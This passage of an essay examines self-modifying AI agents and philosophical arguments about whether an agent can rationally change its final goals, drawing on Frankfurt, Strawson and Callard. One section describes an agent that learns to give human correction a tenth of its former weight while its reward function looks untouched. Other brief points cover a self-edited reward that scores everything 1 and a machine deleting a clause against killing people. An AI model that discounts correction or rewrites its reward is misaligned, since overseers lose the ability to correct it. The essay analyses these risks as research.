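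If this program can edit its reward function and plans realistically, it will judge the edit by the function that rewards captures. Fitness explains why the program has that function, but the program doesn't use fitness to make decisions. Tracing F0 back to the outer process therefore explains where it came from, but doesn't reveal an earlier function that the agent used to choose it.

In biological evolution, animals with some reward systems leave more descendants than animals with others. Biologists can describe the result with a number, fitness, but nothing has to calculate it, and no one chose reproduction as the standard. In engineering, however, a designer often specifies the measure. Meta-learning uses one learning process to improve another. Typically, an outer process adjusts an inner learning algorithm to increase its average reward over many tasks, and the designer sets both the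 outer process and its objective.

### Self-modification without an outer optimiser

In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) tried to reduce this dependence on the designer. In an ordinary neural network, a fixed algorithm written by people updates the weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds to its input. Their network updates all its own weights, including those that control how it makes further updates.

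The network has to reuse the same numbers to change all of a layer's weights. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights but produces only 100 outputs at a time. However, multiplying each number in one list of 100 by each number in another gives 10,000 products, enough to specify a change to every weight.

They call their method fitness monotonic execution. It works as follows:

1. Put one or more networks with random weights in a pool.
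2. Pick a network at random, giving better chances to those with a higher average reward per step.
3. Run it in the environment for a fixed number of steps while it changes its own weights.
4. Add the changed network to the pool and repeat from step 2.

If three networks' chances of being run are in the ratio 1:2:4, for instance, the best one runs four times as often as the worst. The outer program never calculates how to change a weight. It doesn't stop a network from making itself worse, but it runs the altered version less often.

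In the simplest experiment, the network chose between a lever that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the method produced a network that always chose the better lever. This was no faster than hill climbing, in which the experimenters added random noise to the weights and kept the best result. On the harder task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that selection had favoured good ways of changing as well as good behaviour. When they swapped the levers at random times, the networks learned to adapt, but only if they received the reward as an input.

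The tasks were very small, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their method is itself a simple meta-optimiser. The method removes the need for people to write a rule for changing the weights, but it keeps the average reward, the preference for networks that score well, and the environment that issues the reward, none of which the networks can edit. A network with random weights also can't have used any reward function to approve its first change, because it doesn't yet compare possible futures. The reward affects only how often the changed network runs afterwards.

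Kirsch and Schmidhuber also prove that self-modification doesn't expand what a network can in principle compute. For any network that rewrites its own weights, a larger network with fixed weights and a memory can produce the same outputs by storing the first network's weights in memory and updating them there. An observer who saw only the outputs couldn't tell whether the system had rewritten its rule or followed a fixed one. This result resembles the representation claim and has the same weakness, since the fixed network is just a way of running the changing one. The difference matters in practice because someone has to set the fixed network's weights, whereas the self-modifying method leaves no weights for anyone else to adjust.

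### What the Darwin Gödel Machine can edit

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies the same combination of self-modification and outside selection to programs that write software. It replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) describes how it works and analyses its public logs.

The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to solve programming tasks. In a typical round, the system picks a parent from the archive and a task that the parent failed. A separate language model reads the record of the failure and proposes a general improvement. A coding agent, which in the main version is the parent itself, then makes the change in the parent's code. The new agent first attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 or 60 more if it does well enough.

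If a parent's score is s and it already has c children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) / (1 + c).

A childless agent that solves half its tasks gets a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth gets about 0.05. Once the better agent has four children, its weight falls to 0.1. The system therefore favors high-scoring agents but still explores less successful lines.

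The agents can change their tools and how they organise their work, but not the language models, the benchmark or the formula for choosing parents. In the main run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, the best score in the archive rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, a later system, chooses parents by the success of their descendants instead of their own scores, but it still measures success on coding tasks.

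### Whether failures and named goals direct the changes

An agent's score can rise without the agent having worked out what was wrong with it. A study by He, from October 2026, tests whether the agents did this. Each change was prompted by a task the parent agent had failed, which the system usually chose at random. Suppose a changed agent solves 5 of the 50 tasks its parent failed. If the choice of task made no difference, the chosen task had a 10 per cent chance of being among the five. Adding up these chances over 145 changes gives 16.4 expected successes on the chosen tasks, but there were only 12.

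The changed agents solved 8.3 per cent of the tasks chosen to prompt the changes and 11.6 per cent of their parents' other failures. The difference could easily be due to chance. The test had about a 0.89 probability of detecting an 8-point advantage, but it could have missed a small one. The system's design may partly explain the result. The system instructed the model that proposed changes to avoid fixes specific to one problem, and it did not show the failure to the agent that carried out the proposal. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

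The designers had also written some goals that the system sometimes assigned in place of a failed task. These included avoiding empty patches, which are answers that change no code, and staying within the amount of text the language model can handle. Of the agents given one of these goals, all those that still worked afterwards and attempted at least 50 tasks had less of the targeted problem than their parents.

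This result leaves out the attempts that failed, so it may make named goals look more effective than they are. With the text-length goal, 18 per cent of attempts produced a working agent, compared with 40 per cent of other attempts. Counting every attempt, the empty-patch goal raised the chance of a working agent with less of the problem by 10 percentage points, and the text-length goal raised it by 3. Neither difference was statistically significant. Changes with a named goal raised the overall score by an average of 0.34 points, almost the same as other changes.

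He then asks whether selection alone could have produced the rising scores. A typical change in the main run fixed about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. He simulated changes that varied in quality but had no effect on average, and applied the system's own selection rules to them. The best score in these simulations had a median of 51 per cent, close to the real system's 50. When every working agent replaced its parent, without selection by score, the real system reached only 23 per cent and the simulation 24. The agents may still have improved themselves in more deliberate ways, but selection alone could explain the real scores.

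Feedback did direct changes in some of He's own experiments. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. With the revised instructions, the model solved 51.9 per cent of those questions, compared with 27.4 per cent of the other questions it had failed. Yet its overall score fell by 19 points on average, often because it had rewritten the line that set the length and format of its answers.

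In a second study, He put those rules beyond the model's reach, and the model did far less damage. He recommends that evaluators do this generally, so that measured gains and losses reflect performance on the task itself. Sutton and Barto kept the reward computation outside the agent for much the same reason.

The same research includes a small example of a bad standard interfering with its own correction. He added a rule telling the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" when the correct answer was "5". In 12 cases, he showed the model a failure the rule had caused, but none of its revisions removed the rule's effect. Six times, the model concluded that it had failed to follow the rule, and two revisions made the rule stricter. The revision prompt had told it to keep the rules for the format of its final answer, but even after He relaxed that restriction, only 1 of 11 revisions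 overcame the rule.

### The fixed score in later work

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study the general case in which an agent edits its prompts, code and tools while its language model stays fixed. The agent can't edit the reward, which gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. They ask when the agent can safely adopt a change that helps with failed tasks but might worsen its results on other tasks.

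Suppose an agent fails 40 per cent of the time, and a change alters its average reward on the remaining cases by at most 0.05. In the worst case, this costs 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 overall, so the change is certain to help if it gains more than 0.03 from the cases that used to fail. A practical test must also allow for errors in measurement, which limits how far the agent can improve. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, the same limit of 0.05 and a total measurement error of 0.02, the test can't approve any further change once the agent's expected reward reaches

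1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.935.

A less cautious estimate of the possible losses can raise this ceiling. But all these guarantees require the same reward function to score the agent before and after the change. If a new version could supply its own reward function, it could choose one that scores every answer 1. Comparing that score with the old version's would repeat the mistake of comparing a score from F1 with one from F0.

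A fixed reward function doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep responding to correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) divides a self-modifying agent into five parts: what it can represent, how it learns, how it decides which changes to accept, its memory, and its reward or utility function. Changes to the first three can leave the agent performing well while making it harder to teach.

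One example is an agent that learns both from rewards for completing tasks and from human correction. If corrections tend to reduce its reward, it has a reason to give them less weight. If it cuts their weight from 0.5 to 0.05, and their effect is proportional to their weight, a person must give ten times as much correction to have the same effect. The agent may still do its usual work well, and anyone who inspects its reward function will find exactly what the designer wrote.

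## Whether rationality forbids dropping a goal

When an agent learns to ignore correction, its code and rewards determine how it changes. Philosophers often assume only that an agent is rational and ask whether it could ever give up its final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. The regress argument assumes that the agent could do so only for a reason that came from the old goal.

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) calls the usual defence of this assumption the finality argument. He finds it in Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, including Omohundro, who argued that an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it already has. On this argument, only a higher goal could justify changing the final goal, and by definition no goal ranks higher, so the agent keeps its first final goal for ever.

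If the argument is sound, no machine can be autonomous in Kant's sense. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it works out for itself how to reach a destination. For Kant, an autonomous agent gives itself its law, so it also decides what to aim at. Totschnig thinks a future AI could do this, though he doesn't claim that anyone could build one now.

He starts with two objections that he considers inconclusive. The first is that people do change their final goals, as when someone who has given years to a political cause decides to live for her family instead. Defenders of the finality argument reply that she never had a settled final goal, only a muddle of instincts and social influences left by evolution. The second is that never reconsidering a goal seems unintelligent, but they reply that this may be a human prejudice. He grants both replies some force and turns to an assumption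 behind the argument, that what an agent believes about the world has no effect on what it ultimately wants.

### When the concepts in a goal change

His first argument against this assumption has four steps:

1. Any statement of a goal uses concepts.
2. An agent understands those concepts through its general understanding of the world.
3. An agent that learns from experience revises that understanding.
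4. Its understanding of the goal may therefore change too, even if the wording of the goal stays the same.

Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible and which is powerful enough to turn the universe into them. Totschnig, borrowing a question from the philosopher Steve Petersen, asks whether an object shaped like a paper clip still counts as one if there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. If the AI concludes that it doesn't, converting the universe would defeat the goal, so the AI will stop long before that.

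Petersen suggests that a designer might avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes, without mentioning what the objects are for. Totschnig replies that technical terms also depend on theories. Since 1983, a metre has been the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so anyone who specifies a length in metres relies on current physics. If that physics turned out to be confused, the AI would have to reinterpret the goal or give it up as meaningless.

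Totschnig asks what we would do with a goal that mentioned "aether" or "phlogiston". Phlogiston was the substance that many eighteenth-century chemists believed escaped from burning objects. Suppose someone in 1750 had told a machine to keep the phlogiston in a warehouse from escaping, and the machine later learned about oxygen. It could read the instruction as its author understood it and conclude there is nothing to protect, or as the author would have understood it with modern knowledge and prevent fires. The wording doesn't settle which reading is right. Totschnig compares this with the long dispute over how to interpret an old constitution.

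He concludes that such reinterpretation amounts, for all practical purposes, to an agent deciding what its goal will be. That depends on how the new interpretation comes about. Suppose the AI can either convert everything into 1,000 objects shaped like paper clips, with nobody left to use them, or stop at 100 that people can use. (The numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Paper clips, if shape is enough | Paper clips, if they must be usable |
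|---|---|---|
| Converts everything | 1,000 | 0 |
| Stops early | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI counts by shape, as the first definition requires, and can choose whether to adopt the second. It predicts that adopting the second definition would make it stop early. Under the first definition, stopping early scores 100 and converting everything scores 1,000, so the AI keeps the first definition, just as a realistic agent keeps F0.

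But an agent might not choose its own definitions. Suppose its program counts whatever a trained recognition routine labels a paper clip, and further experience changes the labels. The agent would then stop early without comparing the two definitions. Premise 4 of the regress argument, that only the agent's own actions change its function, would be false, and so would the endorsement claim. The determination claim would still hold, because the agent's design and experience would determine how the labels changed.

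A defender of the regress argument might say that the AI had only learned more about a constant goal, as Dewey's value learner does. But a value learner needs a pool of candidate goals from the start. Nobody in 1750 could have put "keep these goods from combining with oxygen" into the pool, because the concept of oxygen didn't exist yet. The machine would need a rule for forming new candidates, and two machines with the same instruction but different rules could end up with different goals.

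### Whether an agent must find its goal worthwhile

Totschnig considers his second argument incontrovertible. He argues that a general AI would understand goals in general, including where its own came from. It would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value or principle. It would therefore ask what value supports the goal it was given, and adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised.

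Which values it would recognise depends on where values come from, which philosophers disagree about. Values might be part of the objective world, or they might come from an agent's reason, its evolution or its will. He argues that on any of these views, we should expect a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values in the relevant place.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what a machine understands to what motivates it. A machine could know that people value paperclips only for holding paper together and still choose whatever action makes the most of them. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a superintelligent paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. For such a machine, the relevant question is which goal would lead to more paperclips. The paper also describes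 a still more powerful AI that orders the machine to switch, a case like that of the villain with the brain scanner.

A designer could build a machine that drops any goal it finds unjustified. The machine could do this even if the old goal gave it no reason to, so the endorsement claim would be false of it. A defender of the regress argument would reply that the designer's rule, rather than the old goal, had settled the change. That is right if the rule lists acceptable values. But if values are objective facts that a sufficiently intelligent machine can discover, as some philosophers believe, machines with very different first goals might all end up with the same one. Their designs would still explain why they looked for values, but not which ones they found, since that would depend on the facts.

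Each side in this debate accuses the other of imagining future AI wrongly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against attributing human traits to machines, while Totschnig says that they picture a future general AI as one of today's programs, which blindly carries out its task. Segerdahl (2022), responding to Totschnig, observes that the discussion's overall aim seems to be to project the right human self-image onto future AI, and asks whether that aim is meaningful.

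Totschnig concludes that we needn't fear a paper clip AI or "similar monsters", but also that we can't hope to control a superhuman AI by choosing its goal well. His argument supports the second conclusion more clearly than the first, because an AI whose future values nobody can predict might come to recognise terrible ones.

### An imperfect reasoner with a fixed goal

The article's journal also published a commentary by a computer scientist, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020). Dennis agrees that a rational agent may select an action that changes its goal, but for reasons that have little to do with the meaning of goals. The finality argument assumes that the agent has a perfect model of the world, but no agent can have one, because it would have to be as complex as the world itself. Even an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility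 might therefore change its utility function by mistake.

She adds that a well-designed agent may not always pick that action. If time is short, it may take the first option that is good enough. It may prefer a small, safe gain to a larger but riskier one. Some programs prefer any action that meets a logical condition to any action that doesn't, even if the latter would score much higher. Agents like these might sometimes change their utility functions on purpose.

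For example, suppose a cautious agent counts paper clips. If it keeps its present function, it has an even chance of making 20 or none, so it expects 10. If it lets a customer install a different function, it is certain to make 8. It accepts the 8, although its own count ranks this below the gamble. (These figures are invented.)

Dennis admits that one could treat such methods as approximations to a more complicated utility function. If the agent scores each outcome by the square root of the number of paper clips, the certain 8 scores about 2.83, while the gamble has an expected score of 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24. So the endorsement claim holds for the square root, though not for the simple count. That helps the regress argument only if somebody could have found the square root in the agent's design before it chose, because otherwise it is another function made up to fit the choice.

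She disagrees with Totschnig mainly about autonomy. She imagines an agent whose highest function is to serve humanity. It makes paper clips until it judges that the world has enough, then gives itself a new function for making something more useful. Totschnig would presumably say that the agent isn't fully autonomous, because its highest function never changes. She doubts this, since the agent would adopt and drop goals so flexibly that many people would call it fully autonomous, and philosophers haven't settled what "autonomous" means.

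She also points out that some of his own accounts leave an agent with values it can't change once it has them. If those values don't rule out full autonomy, it is hard to see why an unchanging utility function should. It would be strange if the difference depended on whether a program stored its values as symbols or numbers. And if designers could supply the unchanging values and state them accurately, an AI might be both fully autonomous and reliably friendly.

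This is an objection to a conclusion people draw from the regress argument, not to its premises. Even if F0 settles every later change, it takes a further argument to show that the agent isn't free, and Dennis gives some reason to doubt that a fixed function at the top is enough to make it unfree.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object to a different part of the finality argument. They accept that an agent's goal may be clear and constant in meaning, but deny that rationality requires the agent to keep it. They dispute part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that we can expect a superintelligent AI to pursue certain subgoals whatever its final goal is, because they help with almost any goal. Keeping its final goal is supposed to be one of these subgoals.

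Means-rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, while ends-rationality is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns means-rationality, because its defenders want it to cover even agents that may have no good reasons for their final goals.

In a critic's simplified version of one example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it.

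1. On Monday Marian has the goal and does the first day's work, but doesn't press the button.
2. Overnight the goal disappears.
3. On Tuesday she leaves the wall unfinished. Since she no longer wants to paint it, she isn't failing to take the means to any goal she has.

According to Southan and colleagues, Marian never fails in this sequence to take a required means to a goal she has at the time, so she is never means-irrational.

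A common view of instrumental rationality seems to allow dropping a goal. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* (Way 2010) explains the requirement as either intending the means to an end or not intending the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways for someone who violates this requirement to comply. A student who intends to pass an exam and believes that she has to study to pass, but doesn't intend to study, can start intending to study, give up on passing, or stop believing that studying is necessary.

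Some philosophers object that these three ways out are not equally good. A student who talks herself out of believing that she needs to study seems less rational than one who opens a book. If giving up the end is also worse than taking the means, rationality might permit an agent to drop its goal but still favour keeping it. Way defends the requirement by arguing that three serious objections to it all depend on the same assumption about the reasons behind it, and that we can reject this assumption.

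Southan and colleagues use the timing argument to claim only that dropping a goal isn't instrumentally irrational. They don't deny that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, or that keeping one is usually rational. They also don't predict that any AI will drop its goals.

An agent may have other reasons to keep a goal. If murder is wrong, Gandhi has a moral reason to refuse the pill that would make him a murderer. A person whose life would go worse without some goal has a self-interested reason to keep it. But the instrumental convergence thesis can't rest on these reasons, since it is supposed to apply even if there are no moral facts and the AI has no well-being.

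### The decision on Monday

The obvious objection is that on Monday, when Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't get painted unless she presses it. A person is means-irrational when she doesn't take the necessary means to her goal, and this can happen long before the goal fails. On this view, Marian is means-irrational on Monday, and what she wants on Tuesday is irrelevant.

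Southan and colleagues discuss this as the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure now that you will lack the means to your goal later. If Marian wants to paint on Tuesday, for example, it would be irrational for her to throw away the only paintbrush on Monday. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian drops the goal, she won't fail at anything she wants to do on Tuesday, as she would if she kept the goal but had no brush. They conclude that means-rationality doesn't forbid an agent from setting itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails.

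Another of their examples shows where the two sides disagree. Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it. On Monday night she can keep or drop this goal, and on Tuesday a friend will offer her cake.

| What Ronya does on Monday | Offers she refuses | Offers she refuses while she has the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Drops the goal | 1 | 0 |

Critics count the refusals in the middle column, which gives Ronya a reason to keep the goal. Southan and colleagues instead count the refusals in the last column, where the two choices are equal.

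Southan and colleagues use the last column only to judge whether Ronya has done something irrational. They don't assume that her only aim is to keep it as low as possible, as it would be for the hedonistic agent. If it were, she would drop every difficult goal, because a goal with a 70 per cent chance of failure would add 0.7 failures on average if she kept it and none if she dropped it.

Their exception seems hard to defend for most goals. Suppose a dying woman intends her niece to inherit her house. She knows she must sign a will today, but she doesn't. When the plan fails she will be dead and have no goals, yet she has plainly failed to take the means to her end. The exception doesn't excuse her, because it covers only cases where the missing means is the goal itself. But the reason given for the exception, that the failure comes after the goal has gone, would excuse her too.

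The argument works better for goals that are conditional on the agent still having them. Most people who plan to eat cake tomorrow mean to eat it only if they still feel like it. If Ronya plans on Monday to eat cake the next day but loses her taste for it overnight, skipping the cake doesn't go against what she wanted on Monday. Wanting a wall to be blue, or a niece to have a house, usually isn't conditional in this way.

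Whether an agent drops a goal immediately or arranges to lose it later also matters. A student who stops intending to pass her exam never has the forbidden combination of attitudes, because she loses the goal and her reason to study at the same moment. Marian does have it on Monday, because she intends the wall to be blue and believes that pressing the button is necessary, but doesn't intend to press it. Not having begun to paint the part that matters doesn't excuse her. Brunero argues in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence* that someone can be instrumentally irrational about an intention before doing anything to carry it out.

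A program that edits its own reward function is in Marian's position, because it chooses the edit while F0 is in force and the new function takes over afterwards. The timing argument is therefore least convincing in the case the regress argument is about.

Some critics go further and say that an agent indifferent to whether its goal is achieved doesn't really have that goal. On their view, having a goal includes a tendency to choose whatever seems likely to achieve it. If so, an agent that knowingly lets its goal lapse, when doing so does nothing to advance that goal, never fully had it. This would protect the finality argument, but it has the same drawback as defining a reward function as whatever explains an agent's choices.

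### What rationality permits and what a maximiser will do

"A rational agent keeps its goal" can mean that keeping the goal is useful to the agent, that dropping it would be irrational, or that the agent will in fact keep it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in drawing a similar distinction about power. Power may be useful for a wide range of goals, but that alone does not show that superintelligent agents will seek it.

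Predicting whether an agent will drop a goal requires knowing how the agent works. A realistic paperclip machine won't adopt a function that counts cakes if it would then spend its time baking. But a machine that considers only the present step may adopt it if the change doesn't reduce the number of paperclips it makes in that step.

Even the realistic machine might delete a clause against killing people if killing would never increase production, because its choices would stay the same. A designer would want to know about that deletion.

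Southan and colleagues can accept all of this. The realistic machine keeps its function because of how its code scores the future. It would do so even if dropping the function were rationally permissible, just as a person who is free to order tea or coffee may still order tea every time.

The regress argument depends on the prediction. Its second premise, that the function in force ranks whatever the agent does at least as high as its other options, is about behaviour. The premise can be true of a particular machine even if the timing argument is right, and false of Marian even if the critics are right that she is irrational, because people often do irrational things.

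The timing argument could undermine one way of supporting the premise. Someone might argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent would be rational and that a rational agent never drops its goal unless the goal recommends it, so the endorsement claim holds for every such agent, however it is built. If rationality permits dropping the goal without that recommendation, the second step fails. Even if rationality forbids this, the conclusion depends on intelligent agents always doing what rationality requires.

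The word "reason" can cause the same confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what an agent has reason to do from what would be coherent for it to do. A madman ought to intend the means to his mad end if reasons are based on desires, but he presumably ought not to if they are based on what is valuable. Theorists who disagree about what he ought to do could still agree on what he will do next.

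If rationality permits an agent to keep or drop its goal, then two equally rational agents with the same goal, beliefs and circumstances may choose differently. Both might want the wall to be blue, but one judges the future by that goal even if it will later want something else. The other counts only failures at goals it still has and breaks ties by doing whatever takes less effort, so only the first agent presses the button. The determination claim can be true of both, but only because it includes the evaluation rule along with the goal.

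## People who choose their own values

Marian lets a goal lapse, but other people set out to change what they want, like a smoker who tries to lose his taste for cigarettes or a student who hopes a course will teach her to love opera. The regress also comes up in these cases, mostly in arguments about free will and responsibility.

### Desires about desires

People have desires about their own desires, and *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) bases an account of free will on this fact. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. One of Frankfurt's examples is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want to give in to it.

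When we want to have a desire, we often also want it to move us to act. In an example from a lecture handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, a person wants to want to concentrate on her work, and she would hardly be satisfied with an urge that never made her work. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a person's will as whichever desire produces action. A second-order volition is then the wish that a particular desire be one's will.

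Frankfurt compares three addicts who crave the same drug. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and he wants that desire to be the one that moves him, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. If the craving is stronger, he takes the drug against that volition. The willing addict approves of his craving. The wanton addict may have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one moves him. For Frankfurt, people have free will when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by, so the unwilling addict lacks it. The wanton addict lacks it too, because he has no second-order volition for his will to match.

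An unwilling addict who books himself into a clinic is using his second-order volition, his desire about which desires should move him to act, to choose the desires he will have next year. Appealing to that volition doesn't settle what could change the volition itself, and the same problem arises for a higher function that scores reward functions.

### Why the higher desire should count for more

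Watson (1975) objected in *Free Agency* that higher-order desires are only more desires. The addict's wish to be rid of his craving is one more desire in the conflict, and its being about another desire doesn't show that it is more truly his. If he also wants to be the sort of man who doesn't fret about his cravings, his second-order desires conflict. A third-order desire might favour one of them, but its authority would need explaining too. He could also be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his first-order ones.

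Watson looked for the authority in what a person values. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, describes Watson's distinction between a person's evaluative system, which judges what is worth wanting, and the motivational system, which contains the desires it judges. The unwilling addict's craving moves him although he sees nothing good in taking the drug. This conflict explains why the craving seems alien to him better than the rank of his desires does. It doesn't explain how he came to value sobriety, or whether he could come to value something else.

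Frankfurt changed his account in later essays. As the philosopher Greenspan describes the later version, a person must identify wholeheartedly with some of her desires, which means resolving any conflict among her second-order desires. She then doesn't need a third-order desire to settle the conflict. But a person can be wholehearted about something she absorbed in childhood and never examined, so wholeheartedness shows only where the series of higher-order desires stops.

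Callard doubts that approving or disapproving of oneself can produce a new value. She imagines a person with exactly three values. If this person asks whether the first is worth having, she answers as someone who already holds it. She could ask instead whether somebody with only the other two should adopt it, but she isn't that person, so the answer doesn't tell her what to do. She might notice that caring about her looks fits badly with her commitment to equality, and conclude that she shouldn't care about them. But this changes only her belief about what she ought to value, and she may still care about her looks as much as before.

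### Strawson's Basic Argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, turned the search for an earlier standard into an argument that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. His ten steps come to these seven:

1. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are mentally.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are mentally, at least in certain respects.
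3. For that, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making themselves so.
4. Nobody can make such a choice without already having some principles of choice, P1, such as preferences, values or ideals.
5. To be responsible for the result, they must also be responsible for P1, so they must have chosen P1 too.
6. They could choose P1 only by earlier principles, P2, which they must also have chosen, and so on without end.
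7. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

Strawson uses "true responsibility" to mean the kind that, if we had it, would mean it at least made sense to suppose that justice could send some people to eternal torment in hell and others to bliss in heaven. You don't have to believe in either place to understand the idea. He thinks most of us feel that we have this responsibility in ordinary situations. For example, someone is about to spend her last ten pounds on a cake when she sees a person collecting for Oxfam on the steps of the shop, and it seems to her that what she does next is entirely up to her.

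The argument resembles the one about reward closely, but not at every step. (Strawson numbers his principles backwards, so P2 comes before P1, while F0 comes before F1.)

| Basic Argument | Argument about reward |
|---|---|
| What people do depends on how they are mentally | The function in force, with the agent's beliefs, evaluation rule and circumstances, fixes the action |
| Choosing how to be requires principles of choice | An agent adopts a function only if the function in force ranks doing so at least as high as not doing so |
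| People chose P1 by P2 | The agent adopted F1 by F0 |
| Responsibility requires that people chose every set of principles they have used | No counterpart |
| Nobody is ultimately responsible | Each new function depends on an earlier one, back to F0 |

Strawson's argument requires a weaker premise than the endorsement claim. A man who thinks he should stay sober may still let his friends talk him into a new habit that he ranks below his old life. The endorsement claim is false of him, but Strawson's argument still applies because he gave in partly through a weakness he didn't choose.

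Strawson's series is endless only because of the requirement that has no counterpart. In practice he also traces each person's history back to a first deliberate effort at self-change, which heredity and early experience produced, so both arguments end in something nobody chose. Strawson concludes from this that people don't deserve ultimate praise or blame for how they turn out, but he writes that they can change in certain respects. He suspects that North Americans exaggerate how much people can change and that Europeans may underestimate it.

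Chance weakens the determination claim, but it makes no difference to Strawson's argument, because nobody earns credit for a random event.

Strawson considers three replies. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, as long as they don't act under a threat, a compulsion or a hypnotist's command. This rejects step 2. Strawson accepts that one may define responsibility this way, but says the definition leaves out what the story of heaven and hell describes. Robert Kane, who believes in a stronger kind of free will, thinks that people make themselves through efforts of will whose outcome isn't determined, above all when duty conflicts with desire. Strawson asks why a person whose effort happens to succeed isn't merely lucky. The third reply is that a self separate from a person's character makes the final decision. Strawson answers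 that this self would also decide as it does because of how it is.

Other philosophers object that self-creation is too demanding a condition. They argue that ordinary responsibility can hardly depend on something so plainly impossible, and that if a special kind of responsibility does depend on it, people may never have believed they had that kind. Strawson has some evidence that people do believe it, since Kant and Sartre both claimed that people make their own characters, but it is less clear that the woman outside the cake shop would claim this.

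### Aspiring to a value one only partly grasps

Callard agrees with Strawson that earlier principles can't simply generate a new value, but thinks people do create themselves in a more modest sense. She adapts his argument into a dilemma. If a person's new value follows from her old values, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't follow, it came to her by accident or from outside, and she can't take credit for it.

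Many familiar changes in what people value start from values they already hold. A woman joins a gym expecting to come to like exercise. The liking is new, but she wanted it because she already valued health. Callard calls this self-cultivation. Callard also discusses Sartre's young man, who must choose between joining the resistance and staying with his mother. Suppose his existing commitments leave the two options equal, and he decides to devote himself to his mother. His decision breaks the tie, but it doesn't create the value, because he already cared deeply about her.

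Callard thinks aspiration avoids both sides of the dilemma. An aspirant has an inkling of some value and works to grasp it better. A student who wants to appreciate classical music may care about her teacher's approval, arrange to meet a friend at the symphony so that she won't skip it for a film, and pinch herself to stay awake. Somebody who already loved the music would do none of this. The student judges herself by the listener she is trying to become and sees her present self as falling short.

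Her reason for taking the class is what Callard calls a proleptic reason. Part of it makes sense to the person she is now, and part of it only to the person she is trying to become. *Aspiration*, Thomason's review of the book, illustrates this with people who decide to have children. They imagine parenthood, read about it and watch how other people's children behave, and they make the decision in the middle of this longer process.

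Callard rejects the seemingly simpler explanation that the value of music alone guides the student, with no role for her future self. In Callard's view, pinching oneself isn't a normal response to music, and it counts as a response to music's value only because the student is trying to become someone who can listen without doing it.

### Whether the partial grasp is the earlier standard

A defender of the regress argument will say that the inkling Callard describes is itself the earlier standard. Before the student loved music, she had a dim appreciation of it and a wish to appreciate it more, and together these favoured taking the class.

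Callard can accept the determination claim as far as causes go, because she distinguishes what causes a change from what sets the standard for it. The student's early, partial grasp causes her later, fuller one. The later grasp shows what she was trying to understand and how well she was doing, but it doesn't cause anything that came before it. So aspiration doesn't count against the determination claim.

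Whether the endorsement claim is true depends on what we include in the earlier standard. If we count only the values the student fully had before, she may well rank the film above the symphony, which would make the claim false. If we also count the inkling, the claim can be true, provided we can detect the inkling before she chooses the symphony, such as when she tells a friend that she suspects she is missing something.

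Callard's best argument is that the inkling doesn't contain the standard that eventually replaces it. She contrasts the aspirant with a man who wants an entertaining evening but hasn't decided what to do. He knows his aim in outline, which is enough for him to see that he should finish his work in the afternoon. The aspirant can't divide her aim into a part she knows and a part she has yet to fill in. She can't judge with confidence whether she is making progress, so she relies on her teacher. If two students with equally dim inklings studied with different teachers, one might come to love Wagner and the other to find him bombastic. Neither inkling would have ruled out either result.

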